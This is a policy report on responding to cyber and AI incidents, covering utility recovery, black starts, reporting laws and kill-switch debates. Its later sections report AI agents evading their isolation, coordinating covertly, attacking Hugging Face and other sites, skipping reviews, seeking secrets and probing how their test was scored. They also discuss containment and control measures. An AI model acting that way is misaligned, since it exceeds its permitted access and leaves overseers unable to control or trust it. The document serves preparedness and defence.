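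Early findings suggested other causes. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft traced its failure to a software defect it had introduced in July. When some servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the others and overloaded them too, until more than 80% were down. The FAA found that excessive traffic had made its old telecommunications equipment unstable. *No Signs of Hacking in FAA Ground Stop* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the FBI was examining a software update.

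FAA staff saw inconsistent data from two sites and blocked both without waiting for an explanation, and the network became more stable. The agency lifted the ground stop after about four hours, according to Cybernews' *US transport chief reveals reason for national ground stop* (2026). Investigators still had not established the root cause the following day.

Two weeks later, the UK had the opposite experience. The Department for Work and Pensions announced a disruption to some online services on 27 November and later confirmed that a cyberattack had caused it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, though investigators had not published a forensic finding. Regular benefit and pension payments continued throughout.

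In the first hour of a disruption, operators often cannot tell whether the cause is a bad update, a criminal, or an AI agent attacking without instruction. They can disconnect the affected part and protect the essential service before they know the cause, because both steps make sense in all three cases. Suppose that isolating a network needlessly costs £50,000 in overtime, an attacker who stays connected does £5 million of damage, and isolation prevents that damage half the time. Isolation is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2%.

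The cause matters more when engineers start to restore the service. They can remove a faulty update and restart, but if an intruder is responsible, a quick restart may let the intruder back in and destroy the evidence of how they entered.

### The US severity scale and response plan

The US government rates cyber incidents on a six-level scale, described by Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

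| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable effect on national security, public safety or the economy, among other things |
| 4 | Red | Likely to have severe consequences in such areas |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives |

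A break-in can move up the scale as it spreads. It might be at level 1 when one water company has lost its billing system, but would be at level 5 if it were about to cut off water to several cities.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, divides the work of responding to a serious incident, generally one rated level 3 or above. A temporary Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings the federal agencies together. The FBI leads the investigation and tries to stop the attackers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives victims technical help, and intelligence officials collect information about who is attacking and what they may do next. The owner of the damaged system still has to get it working again.

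CISA released a draft update to the plan in December 2024, and the public consultation closed in February 2025. Matthews still described it as a draft in late November 2026, and there is no sign that the government has adopted it, so the 2016 plan is probably still the official one. That plan predates AI that can attack a network without human help.

CISA may also have too few people for a level 5 incident. It has lost roughly a third of its staff, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), citing Nextgov. Its October strategy gives priority to the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage, which is reasonable given its limited staff. But a small town's water company should assume it will get little federal help if fifty utilities fail on the same morning.

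Reporting is slow too. A US rule that would require operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours was still awaiting White House approval on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). A planned British law would allow 24 hours. An automated attacker could complete an attack on the next utility before either deadline, so operators also need a way to warn each other by telephone within the first hour.

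### The response at a water company

Suppose a water company serves 500,000 people and its tanks hold a day's supply of treated water. At 2 a.m. an operator notices that a pump has stopped, although the screen shows it running. The operator should first phone someone at the pumping station who can look at the pump. If the screen is wrong about one pump, the operator can no longer trust it about the others.

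The second step is to isolate the control system by disconnecting it from the office network, outside suppliers and the internet. CISA began urging operators to prepare for this in May 2026 (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The person on the night shift needs the authority to disconnect the system without first contacting a director. Staff should leave the affected computers on where it is safe, because switching them off can erase evidence.

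The company then switches to fallback operation, with staff running pumps and checking the water by hand. Suppose 12 sites each need one trained person around the clock, in two 12-hour shifts. If each person works four shifts a week, the company needs 42 people. With 30, it can keep only eight sites running. CISA therefore advises operators to work out in advance which customers are critical and what equipment is needed to serve them. For example, a hospital with dialysis patients would take priority over a car wash.

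Meanwhile, other staff look for a clean backup. If the intruder entered 30 days ago and the company keeps backups for only 14 days, every copy may contain the intruder's software. The safest solution is to reinstall the programs from the manufacturers' originals and copy back only the data. Engineers should do this on a separate network and compare important settings, such as the amount of chlorine, with paper records.

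They have to restore systems in the order in which the systems depend on one another. These times are invented.

| System | What it needs first | Days to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Internal network | Nothing | 1 |
| Staff logins | Internal network | 2 |
| Control servers | Staff logins | 3 |
| Remote control of pumps | Control servers | 2 |
| Billing | Staff logins | 4 |

Restoring remote control of the pumps takes at least eight days, because the company has to restore four of the systems one after another. Extra staff could restore billing at the same time. If the company had only one team and it restored billing before the control servers, staff would have to run the pumps on site until day 12. Managers may want to bill customers as soon as possible, so the company should decide the order of restoration before an attack.

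The last step is to reconnect to the outside world. Before doing so, the company should find out how the intruder got in and close that route, because otherwise an automated attacker could return the next day with very little effort. It should then restore connections one at a time, with the hand crews still on standby.

### Restarting a power grid from nothing

A day's supply in the tanks is not much if the attack has also cut the electricity. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Restarting a grid without outside power is called a black start.

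1. Operators find out what still works and open the switches between parts of the dead network, so that they can reconnect it in pieces.
2. A few stations start on their own power. Hydroelectric stations are well suited to this because they need little electricity, and some gas turbines have a diesel generator or battery to start them.
3. These stations send power along a chosen line to larger ones, which use it to start up. Nuclear plants also get priority because they need power for cooling.
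4. Operators connect customers in small blocks. Supply and demand have to match from moment to moment, and connecting too many homes at once can shut everything down again. Demand is also unusually high at first because fridges and heaters all come on together.
5. Several separate areas grow in this way. Operators match their frequency and voltage before joining them, then reconnect the remaining customers.

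Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. Portugal's main grid was working again shortly after midnight and Spain's by about 4 a.m. Recovery was fast, but the cause was not a cyberattack, most equipment was intact, and Spain could draw power from France and Morocco. Great Britain's standard is to be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

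A cyberattack could leave operators unable to trust their controls. When attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews drove to substations and operated the switches by hand. Power returned within about six hours. The recovery was much easier than restarting a grid that has shut down completely, because the rest of the grid was still running, but it shows the value of equipment that people can operate without computers.

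To restore power, the control room must coordinate every step with power stations and crews, so communications have to keep working during the blackout. Many mobile phone masts have batteries that last only a few hours. If the phones fail after four hours and the first large power station takes six hours to start, the crews need radios or satellite phones.

Backup generators need enough fuel to keep control rooms, radios and substations working until the grid returns. Tankers can bring more, but drivers need to be told where to go, and most fuel depots need electricity to pump. In February 2021, a winter storm nearly shut down the Texas grid. *The Wall Street Journal* found that nine of the 13 main generators reserved for a black start had problems at some point during the storm, some of them with fuel. Sites should store enough fuel for the whole expected restart, which could mean five days'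 worth under the British standard.

The water company needs its own generators for the same reason. If power is out for five days and the tanks hold one day's supply, the company has to pump for the other four.

### Three disruptions, for scale

None of these three disruptions was an AI catastrophe. NotPetya came years before AI could carry out such an attack, the CrowdStrike failure was an accident, and nobody has publicly shown that AI played an important part in the attack on Jaguar Land Rover.

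| Event | Estimated cost | Duration | What allowed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion worldwide | About 10 days to rebuild the shipping company Maersk's network | One surviving copy of key data, and manual work |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | $5.4 billion for large US companies | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, about 10 days to repair nearly all machines | A known fix, and people to apply it |
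| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion in the UK | About five weeks without production | Restoring payments and parts first, and financial support |

NotPetya was destructive software that Western governments attributed to the Russian military. It reached companies through a Ukrainian accounting program and spread around the world within hours. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that only one copy of the data controlling access to Maersk's network had survived, on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Maersk's chairman later said that employees working by hand had kept shipping volumes at about 80% of normal.

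A faulty CrowdStrike update disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance analytics firm Parametrix estimated that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, but people had to repair many of the crashed machines in person. Repairing all 8.5 million at 15 minutes each would take more than two million hours, or about a year's work for 1,000 people.

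Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025 and began restarting production in October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body, estimated that the attack cost £1.9 billion and affected about 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers left without orders. The company restored its systems for paying suppliers, distributing parts and registering cars before it restarted the factories. The government also guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan. Restoring the systems would have helped much less if the suppliers had gone bankrupt in the meantime.

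These examples are more useful for deciding how large an attack to plan for than for estimating how likely one is. A planner can ask what would happen if AI let one group stop ten companies of that size in the same week. Multiplying the cost by ten gives £19 billion, but the total could be higher because the companies would compete for the same repair specialists. It could also be lower, because multiplying would count the bankruptcy of a supplier shared by two of the companies twice.

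### Using AI to find flaws first

In October 2026, the UK government announced that two AI pilots had helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in its systems (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The government plans to extend the programme.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a pilot in which nine government organisations used AI to check code they had already published. They recorded 407 findings in a month. The AI processing cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The organisations fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

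This is impressive value, but not every finding was a danger, because the organisations already knew about some of the 407 and had protected against them. The "over a thousand" in the announcement are also potential vulnerabilities, so they do not show how many successful attacks the pilots prevented.

Through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview early with large technology, security and financial organisations, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, instead of releasing it to everyone, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. Giving these organisations a head start is sensible because one repair to widely used software can protect millions of machines. But a water company benefits only after it has installed the repair.

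### The queue for repairs

The government teams found that AI produces possible flaws much faster than people can check them. Suppose it finds 500 a week and the maintainers can check and repair 100. After ten weeks, there is a backlog of 4,000. If an attacker could use only 5% of the flaws, the maintainers could repair all 25 of those each week, provided they could identify them. It may therefore be better to use the next AI system to sort the findings than to produce more.

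Once a repair exists, operators still have to install it. The NCSC now advises them to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. This is difficult for a water plant that can stop its control system only a few times a year.

Fast repairs can also cause failures. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that operators can patch at machine speed and risk breaking essential systems, or delay and leave them exposed. If one update in 1,000 causes an outage, a company that installs 12 updates a year has about a 1% chance of at least one outage that year, while a company that installs 200 has about an 18% chance. The White House blamed patching and upgrade failures for the November disruptions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026).

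A company can reduce the danger by updating one plant first and waiting a few hours before it updates the rest. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its 2024 failure. Waiting leaves the other plants exposed a little longer, but it is usually worth the added risk if staff can run them by hand and the company can reverse a bad update quickly. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the company may do better to disconnect the other plants from outside networks while it tests the update.

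Some old equipment will never get security updates because its manufacturer no longer supports it. The NCSC advises organisations to replace such systems or take them offline if they connect to the internet. A water company can't switch off its only pump controller, but it can often disconnect it from the internet and send someone to the pump instead. That costs more in wages every year but also gives staff regular practice at running the plant by hand.

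## Responding when AI systems act outside anyone's control

Disconnecting a water company's control system protects only that company. If the attacker is an AI agent that nobody told to attack, responders also have to stop the agent itself, because it can move on to another target.

Loss of control, in the strict sense, means regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. No publicly known incident had reached that point by late 2026. But responders to that year's break-ins by OpenAI's agents had to take the same first steps that a loss of control would require.

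### From the first sign to removing the threat

A full response has five steps.

1. Detection: somebody notices unusual activity. It may be the developer, whose monitoring software flags an agent, or the victim, who finds an intruder.
2. Verification: responders establish whether an AI system is involved, whose it is and whether it is still running.
3. Escalation: they tell the people who can order stronger measures, and warn other likely targets.
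4. Containment: they stop the incident from spreading, usually by cutting off the system's access to accounts, computers or networks.
5. Removal of the threat: they find any remaining copies and fix whatever allowed the incident, then restore access.

Responders can start one step before finishing the previous one. A developer can suspend a suspicious agent in seconds and work out afterwards what it was doing, because a needless suspension does little harm. But a government considering a national network shutdown needs much better evidence before acting.

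Even detection can be hard inside a single company. In *Cyber security*, Miller describes what his security firm, HelmGuard, found when it began monitoring its AI agents. They had changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and one had tried to obtain secrets from live systems before the firm's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where they were easy to miss. Miller's firm has a commercial interest in the problem, but the example shows why a developer needs a record of every step an agent takes as well as its final result.

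Once the damage has stopped, responders can easily neglect the last step, which is to remove the threat itself. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that if they lift containment while the threat remains, they will have to start over. After an accident, they may only need to disable the mechanism that several agents were using to coordinate. But a system that is working against them could have left dormant copies elsewhere that restart when networks return. The only certain remedy Gruetzemacher sees is to keep some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely, perhaps while replacing the affected equipment. He doubts that any government would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

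### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cyber skills and had meant to keep about 1,200 of them isolated from one another. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the agents found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing. About 700 of them then took part in the attack.

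The other case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal.

| Incident | Date | What happened | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Attack began | 0 |
| | 13 July | Attack ended | 2 |
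| | 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it | 5 |
| | 20 July | OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 9 |
| Medicare | 18 June | Agents gained access | 0 |
| | 10 September | The Australian government received a report | 84 |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and four days later OpenAI traced it to its own agents and moved to contain them. By then, the attack had been over for a week. Any agents still running could have attacked somebody else during that week, and a victim that can see only its own network cannot prevent this.

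The 84 days in the Medicare case combine the time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time it took to report it. Better monitoring shortens the time to discovery, while a legal deadline that starts at discovery affects only the time to report. By 20 July, OpenAI had a strong reason to search its records for similar cases, but the Australian government did not receive the report until 52 days later.

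Disclosing incidents promptly can also help other developers. Mondaq reports that Anthropic checked its own agents after the Hugging Face attack and found similar incidents. If Hugging Face had not disclosed the attack, Anthropic might have found them much later.

In both cases OpenAI could still stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, so neither was a loss of control in the strict sense. The cases are good evidence about detection, verification and reporting, but they provide little evidence about how responders would contain a system that had copied itself beyond its developer's reach.

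### When an incident becomes an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. Detection relied on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with limited outside checks. The study recommended a shared definition of loss of control, well-defined escalation procedures that developers rehearse, and protected channels for their employees to raise concerns. It also suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting.

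Reporting has changed most since then. California and the European Union now require developers to report some serious incidents, New York will follow in January 2027, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other. But these arrangements don't establish when a government should declare an emergency or what it should do next.

The US severity scale for cyber incidents is a partial substitute, since it rates an attack by its effects, whoever or whatever is behind it. It would work for agents that were about to cut off a city's water. It is less useful for a system that has escaped its developer's control but done no damage yet, which is probably when it would be easiest to stop.

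A better threshold would use facts that responders can check within about an hour. For example, a government could treat an incident as an emergency if the developer cannot account for every running copy of a system, or if the activity continues after the developer has ordered it to stop. Both tests require knowing which developer to ask, and in the Hugging Face attack nobody knew that until 20 July. Any threshold therefore needs a second version for unidentified attackers.

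### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher proposes different responses for two kinds of incident. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. In an accidental one, people lose control because systems interact too fast, become too closely connected, or have taken over work that humans can no longer do.

For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic measures that interrupt a process and are easy to reset. US stock exchanges, for example, normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. The rule works without anyone knowing why prices are falling.

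An adversary can adapt to a fixed rule, so Gruetzemacher recommends stepped escalation. Officials would start with limited measures and move to more severe ones, with more senior people authorising each successive step. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

He also divides incidents into three classes according to how much infrastructure responders would have to disrupt.

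| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no major disruption to infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against them | Automatic shut-off, limits on what agents can do, human approval at set points |
| 1: significant restrictions | Cutting parts of the network, denying access to computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks |
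| 2: widespread shutdown | Turning off power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The Hugging Face attack would be in class 0, since OpenAI could deal with its agents without disrupting anyone else's infrastructure. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to require closing just two or three data centres. If a system has spread beyond one data centre, it has probably spread to many, so officials may have to go straight from a cheap measure to a very expensive one.

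He doubts that circuit-breakers suit class 2 except in extreme circumstances, because of the harm a false alarm would do. False alarms could be common. Suppose one agent task in a million is dangerous, and a detector catches every dangerous task but also flags one harmless task in 10,000. In a million tasks it would raise about 101 alarms, and only one would be real. A hundred false alarms are tolerable if each one only pauses a company's agent, but not if each one shuts down a country's power grid.

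Circuit-breakers are also poorly suited to one of the accidents Gruetzemacher lists. In what he calls "slow capture", a society comes to depend on AI over many years, while people lose the skills to replace it and oversight weakens. No sudden event would trip an automatic switch, and a switch that tripped anyway would cut off systems people had come to depend on. Keeping staff practised in working without AI would do more to address slow capture than a circuit-breaker would.

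His rule that a broken circuit-breaker should disconnect the AI by default has a similar problem. It is right for an agent with internet access, but at an ambulance dispatch centre, disconnecting the AI is safe only if dispatchers can still work on paper.

### Telling an accident from an adversary

The framework assumes that responders know which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two kinds overlap, and he leaves detection and verification out of his study. He argues that a response should still work if detection and verification are poor, but his choice between circuit-breakers and escalation depends on them.

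The Hugging Face attack is hard to classify as adversarial or accidental, even in hindsight. It looks adversarial because the agents got around their isolation, coordinated, and broke into another company's systems. But Gruetzemacher includes emergent coordination among many agents as an example of an accident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how their test was being scored. That suggests they were not seeking to escape human control as such. METR published the report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

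Responders in mid-July had no such report, so they would have had to choose a response while unsure whether the attacker was human. The most dangerous adversarial system might also deliberately behave like a faulty one.

One solution is to combine a circuit-breaker with escalation. An automatic rule would suspend the agents immediately, but only a person could restart them, after checking for copies and finding the cause. Gruetzemacher suggests something similar, in which systems return in a restricted "safe mode" until responders have verified that the threat is gone. If the incident was an accident, this caution will have added some downtime. Treating an adversary as an accident could do much more harm, since a quick restart would give the system another chance to spread, perhaps with better information about how responders had stopped it.

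The combination works for class 0 and for some measures in class 1, but not for a national network or power shutdown, where one unnecessary day could itself kill people. Before ordering a shutdown like that, responders would still need to know what they were facing.

### Shutting down networks or power

The delays in this table are rough judgements, because governments have little or no experience with most of these measures.

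| Measure | Reach | Delay | Collateral harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop agents at one developer or data centre | Only the copies there | Minutes to hours, with practice | Mostly that company's customers |
| Close many data centres | Copies on known commercial computers | Hours to days, because many owners must act | Any bank or hospital that rents the same computers |
| Cut a country's networks | Breaks links between copies, but they can keep running | Hours to days | Payments, telephones and emergency coordination |
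| Shut down networks worldwide | Breaks most links, but local copies survive | Unknown; needs many governments and operators | Severe disruption in every country |
| Shut down power | Any computer without its own supply | Longer wherever there are generators | Medical care, food and water for possibly billions of people |

A government can quickly cut its country off from the internet. In January 2011, the government of Egypt, which had few internet providers, shut down nearly all access within hours and kept it off for five days. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at about $90 million. A similar shutdown in a rich country today would cost much more, because rich countries now depend on the internet far more than Egypt did then.

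Gruetzemacher summarises a 2025 assessment for RAND in which Michael Vermeer describes a complete worldwide shutdown as particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt an AI system, though he expects the system would probably continue to spread.

Vermeer also considers specialised AI tools that would search for a rogue system or compete with it for computing power, though he is unsure how well the competing tools would work. A tool that searches for a rogue system might need as much freedom as that system, so responders could end up with two systems to control. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for removing a threat after containment than for containing it.

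If officials cut off a region's electricity, homes would lose power at once, but many of the computers in large data centres could run on the centres' own generators for a day or more. Officials would need to issue a separate order to stop the generators, and responders would still have to keep power on for the people carrying it out. Vermeer also examines a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse can disable electronics over a wide area. Such an explosion could destroy much of the equipment that a country would need to recover.

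The amount of evidence needed to justify a measure depends on its cost and its chance of working. Suppose an incident could lead to a £100 billion catastrophe, and each measure has a 50% chance of preventing it. A £5 million data-centre shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.01%. The chance must be above 10% to justify a £5 billion network shutdown, and above 80% to justify a £40 billion power shutdown. If copies of the system could survive the network shutdown, so that it had only a 10% chance of working, its threshold would rise to 50%.

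These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real difficulty. Evidence is weakest at the start, when the less disruptive measures are most likely to work. By the time officials are sure enough to justify a more disruptive one, the system may have spread too far for it to succeed. Planners can ease the problem by preparing the country to withstand a shutdown, so that a shutdown would do less harm and officials would need less evidence to order one. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they expect the country to get through it.

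### The British dispute over a "kill switch"

Even a well-judged shutdown needs someone with the legal power to order it. British legislators have tried to create that power through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which aims to protect essential services.

In spring 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel made an early proposal for emergency shutdown powers. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that his amendment would let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give them as much notice as possible, and they could challenge an order in the High Court.

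A right to challenge a shutdown order in court is a sensible protection, but it must not delay an urgent shutdown. In AISI's tests, a leading model typically needed about 15 hours to break into a hardened network, so a shutdown that waited two days for a court hearing would come too late. Judges could instead review the order soon after it took effect and award compensation if it was unjustified.

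In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords. He argued that the government lacked a clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he intended the power as a last resort. It also reports that a US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, was at a very early stage.

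The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. A spokesperson said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). The spokesperson added that companies were responsible for developing their products safely.

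A British power to shut down AI systems would have limited reach, because most leading models run mainly on computers outside Britain. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a related objection from a British cloud company, which wanted British firms to rely less on foreign technology. But limited reach is a weak reason to have no power. If dangerous agents were running in a data centre near London, ministers could need to stop them within hours, whatever was happening in other countries.

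Ministers may already have some of this power. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage and existing laws are not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. No government has used these powers, and a court might have to decide whether they covered an AI system that had not yet caused damage. A specific power would remove some of this doubt.

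In October the Cabinet Office announced that the NCSC and AISI were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The Cabinet Office would also consider how to identify and report near misses. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government proposed its own amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules and a consultation would follow.

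Critics disagree about whether this clause goes too far or not far enough. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller thinks it is too narrow, because it applies when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, and many companies never had oversight. He also reports that when an MP asked a minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Both criticisms could be right, since a clause can cover many companies but apply in few situations.

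By 30 November the Bill had not become law. The prime minister announced that day that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, IBTimes UK reported. A committee could speed up decisions in an emergency, but it doesn't give ministers any new power to stop a system.

### Limits on emergency powers

The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, worries that officials, mainly US state governors, could use fear of AI to claim powers they don't need. Many state emergency laws cover almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement or take over private property.

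Cato wants legislatures to set limits on emergency powers before an AI emergency occurs. To declare an emergency, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a developer's internal warning would not be enough. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would require another vote and new evidence. The law would also specify which powers governors could use for AI incidents.

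Covid-19 supports the case for settling the limits on emergency powers early. Michigan's highest court struck down a law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature approves an extension. Both changes came after governors had used the powers and the argument had become partisan.

Cato says its proposals would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a real crisis, but that is hard to reconcile with its requirement for independent findings first. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its own agents. METR's independent report appeared more than six weeks after the attack began, too late even for the 14-day vote.

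Legislatures could solve this by requiring less evidence for shorter orders. For example, a governor could close a data centre for 72 hours on the advice of a public cyber agency, but would need independent findings to keep it closed longer. This would weaken protection against mistaken orders but allow a response to begin before an investigation ends. Powers to seize property or restrict movement could stay excluded, because they would rarely help to stop software.

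### What developers have to report

Governments can use emergency powers only if somebody tells them about the incident. The three main reporting laws differ considerably.

| Place | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
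| New York, from January 2027 | Closely follows California's | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| European Union | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

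California's law also covers stolen model weights if the theft leads to death or injury. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The European code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

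Neither 2026 incident clearly meets California's test. Nobody is known to have died or been injured. The rule on deception might cover the Hugging Face agents, but only if their behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the rule excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The European code fits better. It gives a company five days to report after learning that its model was involved, so a report on the Hugging Face incident would have been due by 25 July. It is less clear whether European law covers agents that a company is still testing internally.

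Who receives the reports is a bigger problem in the Medicare case. Even if all three laws had applied, they would have required OpenAI to report to California, New York and Brussels, but not to Australia. A duty to notify the victim and the government of the country where the victim is would fill this gap. The duty would probably have to start before the developer was certain that its system was involved, because Hugging Face had to deal with the attack on it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

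These rules mostly don't cover near misses. According to Miller, the British bill would leave companies to report them voluntarily, which he considers a mistake because near misses give early warning. Voluntary reporting can work if people trust it. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. AI companies have more reason to stay silent, since a report could reveal their methods or damage their share price. Governments may therefore have to offer similar protection or make reporting compulsory.

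### The channel between Washington and Beijing

If AI agents from one country attacked infrastructure in another, the targeted country's government might think a state was attacking it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how the United States or China would convince the other that it had not ordered such an attack. OpenAI couldn't have given such an assurance before 20 July, because it didn't know the agents were its own.

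US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He left chip export controls out of the proposal, which probably made it easier to agree on. The two presidents accepted the idea within a week. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

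Bessent said in November that the channel was being set up so that the United States or China could promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

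The next day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that AI should never take major military actions autonomously (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this was not in any written statement from the talks, so it is difficult to know exactly what either side promised.

By the end of November there was no public sign that the incident channel was working. Neither government had published a definition of an incident or said who would answer a call, two details that an investor quoted by The Straits Times considers decisive. A stolen model, an intrusion by AI agents and a market crash could all count as incidents, and each would need different people on the call.

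A channel between governments is also of little use if one side doesn't answer. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Routine test calls would at least show whether somebody answers. The two governments could also use them to rehearse a warning that AI agents from one country may be attacking the other and that nobody yet knows whose they are.

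## Recovering from a long loss of essential services

A destructive cyberattack, or a shutdown that officials order to stop an AI system, could leave a country without essential services for weeks or months. One of the few modern blackouts that long followed Hurricane Maria, which wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017. The last customers got their power back about 11 months later. The first official death toll was 64, but researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about six months. The storm and the blackout both contributed, and the estimate does not separate their effects.

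### What changes after the first week

In a short outage, people rely on stored supplies, such as diesel for hospital generators and food at home. After a week or two these supplies run out, and standby generators built for occasional use start to need oil, filters and spare parts.

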